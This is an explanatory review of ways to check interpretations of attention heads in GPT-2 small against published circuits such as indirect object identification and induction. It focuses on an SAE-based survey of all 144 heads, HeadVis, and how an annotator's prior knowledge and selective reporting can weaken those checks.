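# Checking interpretations of model components against previously studied circuits

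## Circuits, component interpretations and the known cases used as references

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by working out what its internal parts do. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. The parts, or components, include attention heads and MLP layers (both explained below). An interpretation is a researcher's short statement of what a component does, such as "this head copies the name it attends to". A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that together carry out a particular task.

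Interpretations of model components are hard to check because training set the model's weights and nobody decided in advance what any given head was for, so there is no specification to compare them with. When two explanations of a component disagree, that doesn't necessarily mean one is wrong. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* that both can be valid and still differ in framing or level of abstraction. Researchers who propose a new interpretation method therefore tend to try it first on components they think they already understand. If the method reproduces the earlier interpretation, they offer the match as a reason to trust it on other components. Most of these checks use the same handful of circuits, several of which are in GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019.

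### The parts of a transformer, and how to interfere with them

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. Text enters it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each of the model's 12 layers computes an update from the vector and adds it to the vector. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. If x is the stream as it enters a layer, and h₀ to h₁₁ are the layer's attention heads, then the stream after the attention step is x + h₀(x) + … + h₁₁(x). After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability that the token comes next. Because the components' outputs add up, researchers can study what each one contributed.

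Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes weights over the tokens so far and writes a transformed copy of the information at the highly weighted tokens into the stream at the current position. The head is said to "attend" to those tokens. A "query" computed at the current position and "keys" computed at the other positions determine the weights, and a separate pair of matrices, the OV matrices, determines what the head writes. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, 144 in all, and "9.6" usually means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero. Each layer also has one MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, also called a feed-forward layer, which transforms what is already in the stream at each position without using information from other positions.

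To find out whether a component matters for a task, researchers interfere with it and see how the model's output changes. Ablation replaces the component's output with something that carries no information about the prompt. Zeros are the simplest choice, but Wang, Variengien and colleagues (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022) found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output as a sort of constant. They instead used the component's average output over a set of prompts, which removes only what varies between the prompts. The choice of prompts matters a good deal, because a fact that is true of every prompt in the set survives the ablation.

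In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two prompts, puts a component's output from one run into the other, and measures how the answer changes. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer this to replacing the output with zeros or an average, citing an argument that both replacements push the network into states it would never reach on its own. Path patching, a finer variant, changes only what a component sends along chosen routes to chosen recipients. It separates an attention head's direct effect on the output from its effect through other heads.

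Besides heads and MLP layers, people also interpret the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations (the numbers inside it on a given input) as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction is a feature, which human or language-model annotators usually interpret from the text on which it is active. For instance, in *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on the output of a model's first MLP layer and found features that correspond to a number's last digit. One of these is present in the model's representations of "2", "32" and "February".

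### The IOI circuit, step by step

The most used reference is the circuit that Wang and colleagues traced in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification (IOI). The task is to supply the name that completes a sentence. For the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right name is "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average. Most of the numbers that follow are based on this gap, called the logit difference. Wang and colleagues claim that the circuit does something close to listing the names, removing any name that occurs twice and giving the one that remains.

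On the example prompt, the previous token heads act at "went", the token just after the first "John". They attend one token back and write into the residual stream that the preceding token was "John". At the second "John", the circuit detects the repetition by two routes. Duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the stream. Induction heads attend to "went", because what the previous token heads wrote there matches the current token, and they also pass on the position of the first "John" and the fact that the name is repeated. At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads (S for subject, here John) attend to the second "John" and bring these signals to the end of the sentence, where they enter the queries of the name mover heads. Name mover heads copy whatever name they attend to into the output. The signals reduce their attention to the first "John", so they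 attend mainly to "Mary". Negative name mover heads do the same copying with the sign reversed, which makes "Mary" somewhat less likely. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging helps the model avoid high loss from confident mistakes.

| Class | Heads | Position | Attends mainly to | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | "John" came just before |
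| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | where the first "John" is |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | where the first "John" is, and that the name repeats |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | second "John" | which name and which position to avoid |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" | "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" | a push against "Mary" |
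| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | "to" | varies by head | names, once the name movers are gone |

Wang and colleagues found these 26 heads by working backwards from the output. They path-patched each head's direct route to the logits, using sentences with three unrelated names as the second prompt. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 (the name movers) lowered the logit difference sharply, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. To show that the name movers copy names, they measured where these heads attend (on average 0.59 of their attention goes to "Mary") and found that the more a head attends to a name, the more it writes in that name's direction, with a correlation above 0.81. In another test, which didn't involve attention, they put the model's vector for a name through a head's OV matrix and checked whether that name was among the five top-scoring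 tokens. It was more than 95% of the time for the name movers and less than 20% for an average head.

To find out what the S-inhibition heads send, the researchers built altered sentences, some with random names in the old positions and some with the two names' positions exchanged, and patched the heads' outputs from these into normal runs. This separated two signals, one for the name to avoid and one for the position to avoid. The resulting logit difference was close to 2.31 × P + 0.99 × T, where P is 1 if the position signal is the original and −1 if it is inverted, and T is 1 if the name signal is the original, −1 if it is inverted and 0 if the name is random. The position signal therefore has more than twice the effect of the name signal. The formula's error averages 7% of the normal logit difference. When both signals were inverted, the logit difference fell to −3.16, so the model preferred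 "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

Some of the evidence for the early heads comes from outside the task. On sequences of 100 random tokens repeated once, 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads in the model, 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three at attending to an earlier copy of the current token, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five at attending to the token after that copy. Head 0.10 did not stand out at attending to earlier copies, but Wang and colleagues keep it in the same class as 0.1 and 3.0 because it attends to repeated names. They call it "fuzzy", along with 5.8 and 5.9. Some labels in the table therefore have quite a bit more evidence behind them than others. A scoring scheme that gives one point per matched label gives the same credit for 9.9, whose role passed several separate tests, as for 0.10, whose role failed its only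 test on random tokens.

The backup heads were unexpected. Removing all three name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over. The researchers kept the eight with the largest effect that belonged to no other class, a cutoff they describe as arbitrary. These eight heads differ in behaviour. Four behave much like name movers, while head 11.2 favours the first "John", and head 9.7 attends to the second "John" and writes against it.

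A circuit as a whole is usually judged by its faithfulness, which is how well it reproduces the full model's output when everything outside it is ablated. Wang and colleagues ablated the attention heads outside their circuit but left the MLP layers running. The logit difference stayed within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit keeps 87% of the performance. A smaller version with 13 of the heads was about as faithful, so faithfulness alone does not identify a single circuit. They therefore added a stricter test, completeness, which compares the circuit with the full model after the same heads are removed from both. The two behaved alike when the removed heads were chosen at random or by class. But a search for bad cases found sets of heads for which the two differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Those sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers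 could not say what they had in common.

"Interpretability in the Wild" also reports other gaps in its account. It does not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, what exactly the position signal consists of, or how induction heads, which are known for predicting the next token of a repeated sequence, come to supply a position. It suggests that the backup heads may result from dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of the network at random, but does not test the idea. Lack of time prevented a check of the duplicate token and induction heads at the level of individual weights. The account also omits the MLP layers, although ablating the first one reverses the sign of the logit difference, and ablating all the later ones together brings it to −1.1. Later researchers have also revised parts of the account. The circuit remains among the most thoroughly tested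 in the literature, but it is an incomplete reference for checking other interpretations.

### The other usual references

Elhage and colleagues described induction heads in 2021, before the discovery of the IOI circuit, as a circuit of two attention heads in a toy model. In an example from Rai and colleagues, the text is "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D", with "Dursley" split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". The first head stores at "urs" the information that the previous token was "D". At the later "D", the second head uses this information to attend to "urs" and raise the probability that "urs" comes next. Researchers can look for induction heads in any transformer, because random repeated tokens are enough to test for the pattern.

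Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*. They gave the model prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and it favoured two-digit endings above 32. Attention heads in layers 5 to 9 carry the start year to the end of the sentence. MLP layers 8 to 11 then complete the computation, with layers 9, 10 and 11 directly making later years more likely. The circuit alone recovers 89.5% of the model's performance. Hanna and colleagues say they have no conclusive answer to how the MLP layers make the comparison.

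Sources even differ slightly on which heads belong to this circuit. Hanna and colleagues name seven in the text describing their search. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) adds head 6.1, giving eight in the manual circuit it uses for comparison, and Haklay and colleagues also count eight. The extra head hardly matters for the science, but it slightly affects a score computed over eight heads. Later users do not always treat the reference as provisional, and *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) labels the same circuit "ground-truth".

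The docstring circuit (Heimersheim and Janiak, 2023) is from a much smaller model, a transformer with four attention layers and no MLP layers. The model completes a Python function's documentation. After lines describing the arguments "state" and "size", it must supply the name of the next argument in the function's definition.

In *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) also studied GPT-2 small, looking at how it turns three capitalised words into their initials. They used invented phrases such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper" so that the model could not rely on a memorised acronym. They found eight heads in three groups. Four of the heads, the letter mover heads 8.11, 9.9, 10.10 and 11.4, attend to the capital letter of the word whose initial comes next and copy it. When they ablated every head outside these eight to its average, the model did the task as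 well as before.

A successor head is a single attention head that maps an item in a series to the next one, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday" or "1" to "2". To qualify, it must favour the correct successor over the other members of the series for more than half of a fixed list of items, including numbers, days, months and letters. The whole circuit consists of the embedding, the first MLP layer, the head and the output matrix. Gould and colleagues found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, which makes successor heads one of the few references not tied to a particular network.

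Haklay and colleagues collected six circuits for their own comparison, including larger ones such as a 27-head circuit in GPT-2 medium for a task about the colours of objects and a 64-head circuit in LLaMA-7B for tracking which box holds which item. Their version of the IOI circuit has 18 heads, because it leaves out the eight backups from the 26.

The reference circuits in GPT-2 small also share attention heads, so they are not fully independent tests. Head 9.9 moves names in the IOI circuit and letters in the acronym circuit. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attend to the previous token in both. Head 8.11 carries letters in the acronym circuit and start years in the greater-than circuit. A method that interprets head 9.9 correctly in one task is more likely to do so in the other, so three matches in GPT-2 small are weaker evidence than three matches on independent circuits.

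### Two things to check, and two sources of answers

A new result can agree with a reference circuit by picking out the same components (localization) or by describing what they do in the same way (role assignment). An algorithm that returns head 9.9 as part of the IOI circuit has located the head but has not identified its role, which is to copy names. An annotator who is asked to explain head 9.9 already knows that it matters, so a correct explanation is no evidence that the annotator could have found it. Most of the literature addresses one of these tasks at a time. Conmy and colleagues automate the search for the circuit and leave the interpretation of its components to the researcher. Haklay and colleagues take the list of components as given and have a language model assign the roles.

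A head's membership in a circuit can also be graded more exactly than its role. A head is either on a published list or not, even if the list itself is open to doubt. A role is described in English, and whether the description is true can depend on the task. For example, head 5.5 continues repeated sequences on random text and helps supply a position signal in IOI. Calling it an "induction head" is correct but leaves out what it contributes to IOI.

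Most of the reference answers come from published human analyses like the ones above. In these cases the model learned the task through ordinary training, and the reference is the researchers' conclusion about how the model does it, which may contain errors and omissions. Other references are planted mechanisms, which researchers build into a model on purpose so that they know the structure without having to interpret it. Conmy and colleagues used two of these alongside their published circuits, both tiny transformers compiled from short programs. One reverses a list, and the other computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter "x".

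Planted mechanisms are also useful when the annotator is a language model, since it may have read published analyses of known circuits during training. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses compiled programs for this reason, and acknowledges that memorization remains a concern for circuits that arise in ordinary training.

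## Interpretations made by hand, compared with known attention heads

The simplest way to run such a check is to interpret components by hand and then look up what other researchers have found about some of them. The most detailed example is a survey of all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small. Robert Krzyzanowski posted it on a forum in March 2024 as *We Inspected Every Head In GPT-2 Small using SAEs* (robertzk, 2024). *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024), a longer paper from that June, includes the survey.

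Krzyzanowski himself looked at the SAE features that each head seemed responsible for and wrote down what they had in common. Unlike the researchers who traced the IOI circuit, he did not start from a task. He and his co-authors then checked whether his labels fitted the heads that others had already studied.

### From features to labels

Kissane and colleagues trained one SAE on web text for each of the model's 12 layers. In each layer, every head produces a vector of 64 numbers before a matrix converts it into the head's contribution to the residual stream. They joined each layer's 12 vectors end to end and trained the SAE to reconstruct the resulting 768 numbers as a sum of a few features. Most of the SAEs have 24,576 features.

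Since each head has its own stretch of the joined vector, it also has its own stretch of every feature. A feature's direction d can therefore be cut into 12 slices, d₀ to d₁₁, one per head. The share of the feature that belongs to head k is

‖dₖ‖ / (‖d₀‖ + ‖d₁‖ + … + ‖d₁₁‖)

where ‖dₖ‖ is the length of head k's slice. The 12 shares add up to 1, and a feature spread evenly over the layer would give each head about 0.08. If one slice has length 0.9 and the other eleven have length 0.1 each, the first head's share is 0.9 / 2.0, or 0.45. The formula uses only the SAE's weights, so it takes no account of how much each head actually contributes when the model reads a particular text.

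For each head, Krzyzanowski took the ten features with the highest shares. He could see the passages where each feature was most active, a sample of passages where it was less active, the tokens it directly made more likely, and the earlier tokens its information came from. If the ten features shared a theme, he recorded it as a possible role. Eight of the ten features for head 3.0 related to repeated tokens, so he labelled it a duplicate token head. All the features for head 4.11 related to the previous token. Some labels were new, such as "preposition mover" for head 8.1, which copies words like "with" and "from" out of the earlier text.

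In an appendix, Kissane and colleagues call the method a rough heuristic that probably does not capture a head's role completely. It uses only ten features, and the formula that ranks them is an imperfect proxy. Ranking can also make a head with several roles look as if it has only one, when that role is more prominent than the others. They conclude that ten related features are only weak evidence that a head does just one thing, though unrelated features are evidence against it. The method also favours features that depend mostly on one head, so it misses anything that several heads do together, and it doesn't explain what a whole layer does.

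Most heads seemed to do more than one thing. The top ten features were all closely related for only 14 of the 144 heads. Another eight had one or two exceptions, four had two clear themes, and the remaining 118 were more mixed. These counts depend on one person's judgment of which features belong together. For example, all ten features of head 5.10 tracked the subject of the text. Krzyzanowski counted the head as mixed because some of the subjects were unrelated, but the researchers say "context head" would also be a plausible label.

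In one mixed case, the features for head 10.2 suggested that it both copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and completes web addresses. The researchers confirmed this without SAEs by writing prompts for each task and ablating the heads of layer 10 one at a time. Ablating 10.2 reduced performance the most on both tasks. Head 10.2 is also one of the backup name movers in the IOI circuit, so at least three descriptions of it could be correct.

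### The reported matches

The forum post lists nine heads whose labels agreed with earlier research: the induction heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.2 and 7.10, the previous token head 4.11, the duplicate token head 3.0, the successor head 9.1 and the copy suppression head 10.7. According to robertzk, the annotator mostly did not know beforehand which heads others had studied. In the later paper, Kissane and colleagues write more briefly that their interpretations are consistent with previously studied induction, previous token, successor and duplicate token heads, and they offer this as a sanity check that the method picks up something real.

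The paper gives two different counts of the induction heads. Its overview of the layers says the survey identified two of the three known induction heads in layers 5 and 6, but its table of notable heads lists three (5.1, 5.5 and 6.9), as does the forum post. The paper doesn't say which head the survey missed. Head 5.1 may have been labeled only after the follow-up experiments described below, but this is a guess.

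The count also depends on which list of known heads is used. The IOI circuit has four induction heads in these layers, and head 5.1 is not one of them. The table has two of these four.

Heads 9.1 and 10.7 are on the forum post's list but not in the paper's table of notable heads. The paper's evidence for them starts from features rather than heads. In the layer 9 SAE, the researchers came across features that predict the next item in a series, and the formula attributed a large share of them to head 9.1. In layer 10, they found features that make a token from the earlier text less likely, and the formula attributed the largest share to head 10.7. This is good evidence that the formula connects the right features to the right heads, but weaker evidence for the labelling method, because it doesn't show that someone looking at 9.1's top ten features would call it a successor head.

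### The same labels compared with the IOI circuit

The labels can be compared with the heads in the IOI circuit, a longer list that the surveyors did not choose for this purpose. The table of notable heads covers 43 of the model's 144 heads, and 11 of those 43 are in the IOI circuit.

| Head | Role in the IOI circuit | Label in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Duplicate token | Top six features are all variants of "of" |
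| 3.0 | Duplicate token | Duplicate token |
| 4.11 | Previous token | Previous token |
| 5.5 | Induction | Induction |
| 6.9 | Induction | Induction |
| 7.9 | S-inhibition | Reasoning and justification phrases |
| 9.9 | Name mover | Copying, usually names, with some induction |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | Specific concepts, such as what is happening to time |
| 10.1 | Backup name mover | Statements about a physical or spatial property |
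| 10.6 | Backup name mover | Official titles |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | Capital letter completions, with some context tracking |

Five of the labels match (3.0, 4.11, 5.5, 6.9 and 9.9) and six do not. The table of notable heads omits the other 15 heads in the circuit, including two of the three name movers, both negative name movers and three of the four S-inhibition heads. The label for the fourth S-inhibition head, 7.9, seems unrelated to names. Krzyzanowski associated this head with phrases such as "for which", "we believe" and "in fact".

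Krzyzanowski wrote descriptions of all 144 heads, but the table includes only the notable ones. A head's absence from the table doesn't mean its label was wrong, so the comparison doesn't show five successes and 21 failures. The paper also connects head 9.6, a name mover missing from the table, with features that predict a name from earlier in the text.

A label that doesn't match a head's known role isn't necessarily wrong. The SAEs learned their features from ordinary web text, where very few sentences resemble the IOI prompts. A head's top features therefore reflect what it does most distinctively on ordinary text, and its IOI role may be a small part of that. Wang and colleagues found that induction heads played an unexpected part in their circuit, and warned that a component's main function may not describe everything it does. Krzyzanowski and his co-authors noticed that some IOI heads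 had no features that reflected their IOI roles, and suggested that these roles might not be the heads' primary tasks.

Head 10.7 has both a task-specific role and a general one. In the IOI circuit it is a negative name mover. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied the head across the model's whole training distribution and found that its main role is to make a token less likely when earlier layers predict it and it has already appeared in the text. This role explained 76.9% of the head's impact. In IOI, earlier layers usually predict "Mary", so the head makes "Mary" less likely. The labels "copy suppression" and "negative name mover" are therefore both correct, but a strict comparison would record a disagreement.

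S-inhibition heads are especially hard to find with this method. Wang and colleagues identified them by their effect on the queries of later heads. Krzyzanowski could see which tokens a feature makes more likely and where its information comes from, but not which later heads use it. The SAEs are also worse in layers 7 and 8, which contain all four S-inhibition heads. When Kissane and colleagues replaced each layer's attention output with the SAE's reconstruction, the model did about as well as before on IOI for layers 1 to 6, but there were noticeable errors for layers 0 and 7 to 11. In a separate check of 30 random features per layer, they could interpret 70% of the features in layer 7 and 60% in layer 8, compared with an average of 80% across all layers.

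These explanations don't cover every mismatch. Six of the IOI heads (0.1, 2.2, 3.0, 4.11, 5.5 and 6.9) also stood out on random repeated tokens, where their roles are unrelated to IOI. The survey should have a fair chance of finding such general roles. Its table has matching labels for four of the six heads, but it omits 2.2 and lists only variants of "of" for 0.1. The entry for 0.1 may be correct, since a head that attends to earlier copies of a token might well produce several features for a very common word like "of", but it doesn't identify the head's known role.

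Whether an interpretation matches can also depend on which earlier study it is compared with. "Capital letter completions" poorly describes head 10.10's role as a backup name mover, but it fits very well the role that García-Carrasco and colleagues found for the head, which is copying capital letters when GPT-2 small forms acronyms. Kissane and colleagues do not list the acronym heads among the known heads they used for their check, so their survey has at least one apparent success that they did not claim.

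### Why "consistent with" is a weak standard

The same labels can give very different scores depending on which heads are counted. All nine heads on the forum post's list match, because the list includes only matches. Five of the 11 IOI heads in the table match, or five of 26 if the missing heads count as misses. Of the six heads with a role on random tokens, four match. The interpretations could be called "consistent with previously studied heads" under any of these scores, so that claim alone is little evidence of how often the method gets a head right.

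To estimate that, the researchers would have needed to fix the list of reference heads before labelling began, decide what would count as a match, and report the misses along with the matches. Defining a match matters because some of the labels are loose. The table describes head 7.2 as "non-standard induction", and the forum post counts it as an induction head. The label for head 9.9, "Copying, usually names, with some induction", is close to its published role, but a stricter judge might object to the part about induction.

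The comparison should also count heads that were labelled duplicate token heads but are not in the IOI circuit. Krzyzanowski gave head 0.5 this label based on nine features out of ten, one more than for 3.0, and called 4.7 a weak or non-standard duplicate token head. These labels could be mistakes, or the heads could detect repeated tokens without mattering for IOI. Deciding between these explanations requires testing what the heads do, because the circuit only includes heads that affect one task.

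### Tests that could have gone the other way

Kissane and colleagues ran stronger tests elsewhere in the same paper. One used a different model, GELU-2L, a two-layer transformer in which head 1.6 is a known induction head. They began with a single feature that seemed to predict "board" by induction. It is active on "black" if "blackboard" appeared earlier in the text. They considered two other explanations. The feature was not active in random repeated text, as it would be if it responded to induction on any repeated token. It was also inactive after "ran her fingernails on a chalk", where it would be active if it simply tracked the model's confidence that "board" was next. It became active when they added an earlier "chalkboard" to the sentence.

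They then asked whether head 1.6 was responsible for a whole family of such features. They selected all 586 features for which the head's share was at least 0.6 and compared them with a control group of 500 features for which its share was below 0.1. For each feature, they took the token it promotes most and sampled 200 passages containing that token. An induction feature should be inactive just before the token first appears after a given word, and active when the same word appears again. A feature passed if it was active on more than 60% of the occasions when an induction feature should be.

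In the first group, 450 of the 586 features passed (77%). In the control group, only 3 of the 500 passed (0.6%), so features rarely pass by chance. If the formula had been connecting features to the wrong heads, the two groups should have had similar pass rates. The same researchers tried a version of the test on head 6.9 in GPT-2 small, where 117 of 158 selected features passed and none of the controls did.

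This test is narrower than the head survey. It checks whether features attributed to a known induction head behave like induction, but does not test whether a person can correctly name a head's role from ten features. The researchers call it a crude proof of concept and expect their selection method to have many false positives and false negatives.

The other test examined heads 5.1 and 5.5 in GPT-2 small, which earlier research had identified as induction heads. It was unclear why a model would need several induction heads. The researchers found that the top features of 5.1 were active mainly when at least two tokens in a row matched the earlier text. Given "A B C … A B", such a head predicts "C" because both "A" and "B" match. The features of 5.5 mostly needed only "B" to match. The researchers called these behaviors long-prefix and short-prefix induction, then tested the difference without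 SAEs.

The researchers generated random repeated sequences and measured each head's induction score, which is its average attention to the token that induction would predict next. Head 5.1 scored below 0.3 with one matching token and above 0.7 with longer matches, while head 5.5 already scored about 0.7 with one. They also took long matches from real text and replaced the second-to-last matching token with a random one, so that only one token still matched. Head 5.1's score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43.

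Two further measurements were consistent with this. Head 5.1's direct contribution to the predicted token's logit rises sharply once the match is longer than one token, while head 5.5's stays roughly constant. In a random sample of the training text, strong attention by 5.1 was mostly due to long matches, while strong attention by 5.5 was mostly due to one-token matches.

These experiments are much better evidence than the two heads' entries in the list of matches. Labelling both heads "induction" would have fully matched the published labels but missed the difference between the heads. The features led to a specific prediction that ablated or altered text could have contradicted. The result may also help explain why 5.5 is in the IOI circuit and 5.1 is not. In the usual example, "and" comes before the first "John" and a comma comes before the second, so only the token "John" matches. This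 explanation fits the measurements, but Kissane and colleagues did not test it.

Earlier work found long-prefix induction in both of the induction heads it examined in a two-layer model, whereas in GPT-2 small the two heads specialise. Saanum (2025) also reports that some induction heads learn to take account of the tokens before the repeated one, which helps them attend to predictive continuations. Kissane and colleagues also used the features to work out what the position signal in the IOI circuit consists of.

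### Known heads as a starting point in HeadVis

Induction heads are still a common first example for a new method. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present Anthropic's interactive tool for studying what an attention head does across a large range of text. Most of their examples come from Claude Haiku 3.5, a far larger model than GPT-2 small. They begin with induction to get familiar with the tool, and describe it as a clean case in which the process goes smoothly. They use it as a demonstration and don't report how many known heads the tool recovers.

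The usual label, "induction head", leaves out some detail. Induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while some in the middle layers match more loosely. In a poem, one head attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" has not appeared before. When Luger and colleagues broke the attention score down into pairs of features, the pair that contributed most related to the vowel sound the two words share. The head still copies what an ordinary induction head would.

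The researchers then examined two heads that earlier studies had interpreted on narrow tasks. One computes the width of the current line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. On broader text, it also connects the two tokens of a year such as 1776 ("1" and "776") and the pieces of long words such as "interpretability". The published interpretation was correct about line breaks but did not cover these other two behaviours. All three form separate clusters in the head's activations.

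A correctly identified behaviour could still be described inaccurately. From the examples, the head seemed to connect the two parts of any year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tested each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. This limit had not been visible in the attention patterns or the feature pairs.

The other head helps the model pick the answer to multiple choice questions, but none of the passages on which it was most active contained a multiple choice question. Luger and colleagues think its real role is broader, and that it finds content the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat. They are not fully convinced, because they had looked at only a handful of examples in detail and say they don't have a description precise enough to test against the rest.

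In both cases the earlier label came from a narrow task and the later one from a wide range of text. This is also the main difference between the IOI roles and the labels in the GPT-2 small survey. Luger and colleagues write that a head's behaviour on the full distribution "rarely matches what a narrow task suggests". If that is right, induction heads are an unusually easy test, because they behave similarly on artificial repeated sequences and ordinary text. A method that recovers them can still have trouble with most other heads.

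In the last case study in *HeadVis*, Luger and colleagues suspected that a head in the middle layers attends from a place to something that does not belong with it. They wrote 185 sentences listing five cities as being in one country, with one city from elsewhere. The country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others 98% of the time. The pattern was much less clear in ordinary text, where some of the passages that most activated the head weren't about places. They describe the mechanism they found as only part of what the head does.

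## How an annotator's knowledge can contaminate the comparison

An annotator who already knows that head 6.9 is an induction head may interpret its features with that answer in mind, and the resulting label is then partly a copy of the published one. This contamination makes a match weaker evidence that the method works. When Krzyzanowski and his co-authors listed the matching heads in their forum post of March 2024, they added that their annotator "mostly did not know a priori" which heads others had already studied.

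### What the disclosure covers

If the disclosure is accurate, Krzyzanowski did not simply copy each head's published role. But "mostly" leaves open how many heads he knew about, and which ones. The IOI circuit alone has 26 heads, so an annotator who knew nine of them would still mostly not know which heads others had studied. He was most likely to know the famous heads, which are also the most likely to end up on a list of matches. The researchers did not say whether he knew any of the nine they listed.

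The disclosure covers particular heads, not kinds of head. Krzyzanowski evidently knew what other researchers had found heads doing, since his labels include terms from the literature such as "duplicate token head" and "non-standard induction".

It also covers only the annotator, and his co-authors knew a great deal. Kissane had published an online wiki of attention heads in 2023, which the June paper cites as a source for the known induction, previous token and duplicate token heads. Arthur Conmy, one of the two supervisors, had co-written the studies of the IOI circuit, successor heads and copy suppression. Both supervisors gave feedback throughout the project. Nothing suggests that anyone told Krzyzanowski the answers, but the researchers don't describe any arrangement to prevent it or say who decided whether a label matched.

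Kissane and colleagues leave the disclosure out of their June paper, so someone who reads only that paper can't tell whether contamination was a risk.

Another disclosure in the post is more useful because it is more specific. Kissane and Krzyzanowski wrote that they did not know about the earlier report of long-prefix induction when they found the same behaviour in head 5.1. Because they specified who was unaware of which result, a reader can tell exactly which agreement to treat as independent.

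### How knowledge gets into the comparison

Knowing a head's published role can contaminate the comparison most directly. Krzyzanowski worked through the features head by head, using a display that also showed every head's share of each feature, so he always knew which head he was looking at. An annotator can also use a head's known role to decide which features to look for. Kissane and colleagues noticed that duplicate token features in layer 3 drew heavily on head 3.0, a known duplicate token head, and concluded that heads with known mechanisms can suggest which families of features exist. This is a sensible way to explore a model, but if a researcher looks for duplicate token features because of 3.0's known role, finding them is not independent evidence about 3.0.

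An annotator can also do well by knowing only which roles exist. Five of the nine heads on the forum post's list are induction heads, so someone who labelled all nine "induction" without looking at any features would have matched five of them. Kissane and colleagues say that features related to previously studied behaviours were "easier to spot and understand", in contrast to a feature that completes phrases like "three and a half", which they did not expect an attention layer to compute. Familiarity probably helps an annotator recognise a role that is really there, but it may also lead them to see a familiar role in features that only partly fit it. Head 4.7, the "weak" duplicate token head, could be an example of either.

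Expectations also affect when people stop looking. If the first three of a head's ten features look like induction, an annotator who expects induction may stop there, while one who expects something else might read the other seven and find that they don't fit. Krzyzanowski and his co-authors admitted in their post that they had spent little time on each head and had looked at the example passages fairly shallowly. Working this way gives first impressions more weight.

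Physicists have had the same problem with measurements. MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) begin *Blind analysis* with an observation by Richard Feynman and others that new estimates of physical constants were often closer to the published values than the measurement errors should have allowed. This can happen without dishonesty when physicists recheck their equipment after a surprising result but not after an expected one.

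The last two routes arise after the labels are written, so they can spoil a comparison even if the annotator knew nothing about the circuit. One is reporting only the heads that match, as the forum post's list does. The other is judging a vague label generously. "Copying, usually names, with some induction" fits head 9.9 as a name mover, but if 9.9 had been a known induction head, a judge might have accepted the same label because it mentions induction.

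### What contamination costs

A simple calculation shows how much evidence contamination can destroy. A match should change someone's odds that a method is sound by the likelihood ratio:

odds after = odds before × P(match if the method is sound) / P(match if it is unsound)

Suppose a sound method matches the published role 90% of the time and an unsound one matches it 10% of the time. A match then multiplies the odds that the method is sound by 9, so someone who began at even odds should become 90% confident in it. Now suppose the annotator knows the published roles, and this raises the unsound method's match rate to 60%. A match then multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and the same person should be only 60% confident.

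The calculation also gives a rough idea of what "mostly" could mean. If the annotator knew the roles of a fifth of the heads, an unsound method would match 60% of the time on those and 10% on the others, or 20% overall. A match would then multiply the odds by 4.5, raising a probability of 50% to 82%, which is still reasonable evidence. If the researchers had said which heads the annotator knew, readers could have excluded those heads and counted each remaining match at the full factor of 9.

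If each contaminated match multiplies the odds by 1.5, it takes six of them to move the odds further than one clean match. This assumes the matches are independent, which they aren't if all six come from the same annotator's memory of the same paper.

Selective reporting can weaken the comparison as much as prior knowledge does, even when the annotator has none. Suppose researchers check ten heads and report only that the method recovered a known one. With the rates above, and treating the heads as independent, an unsound method recovers at least one of the ten 65% of the time, and a sound method almost always does. The report "we recovered a known head" therefore multiplies the odds that the method is sound by about 1.5, the same as a match by an annotator who knew the answer.

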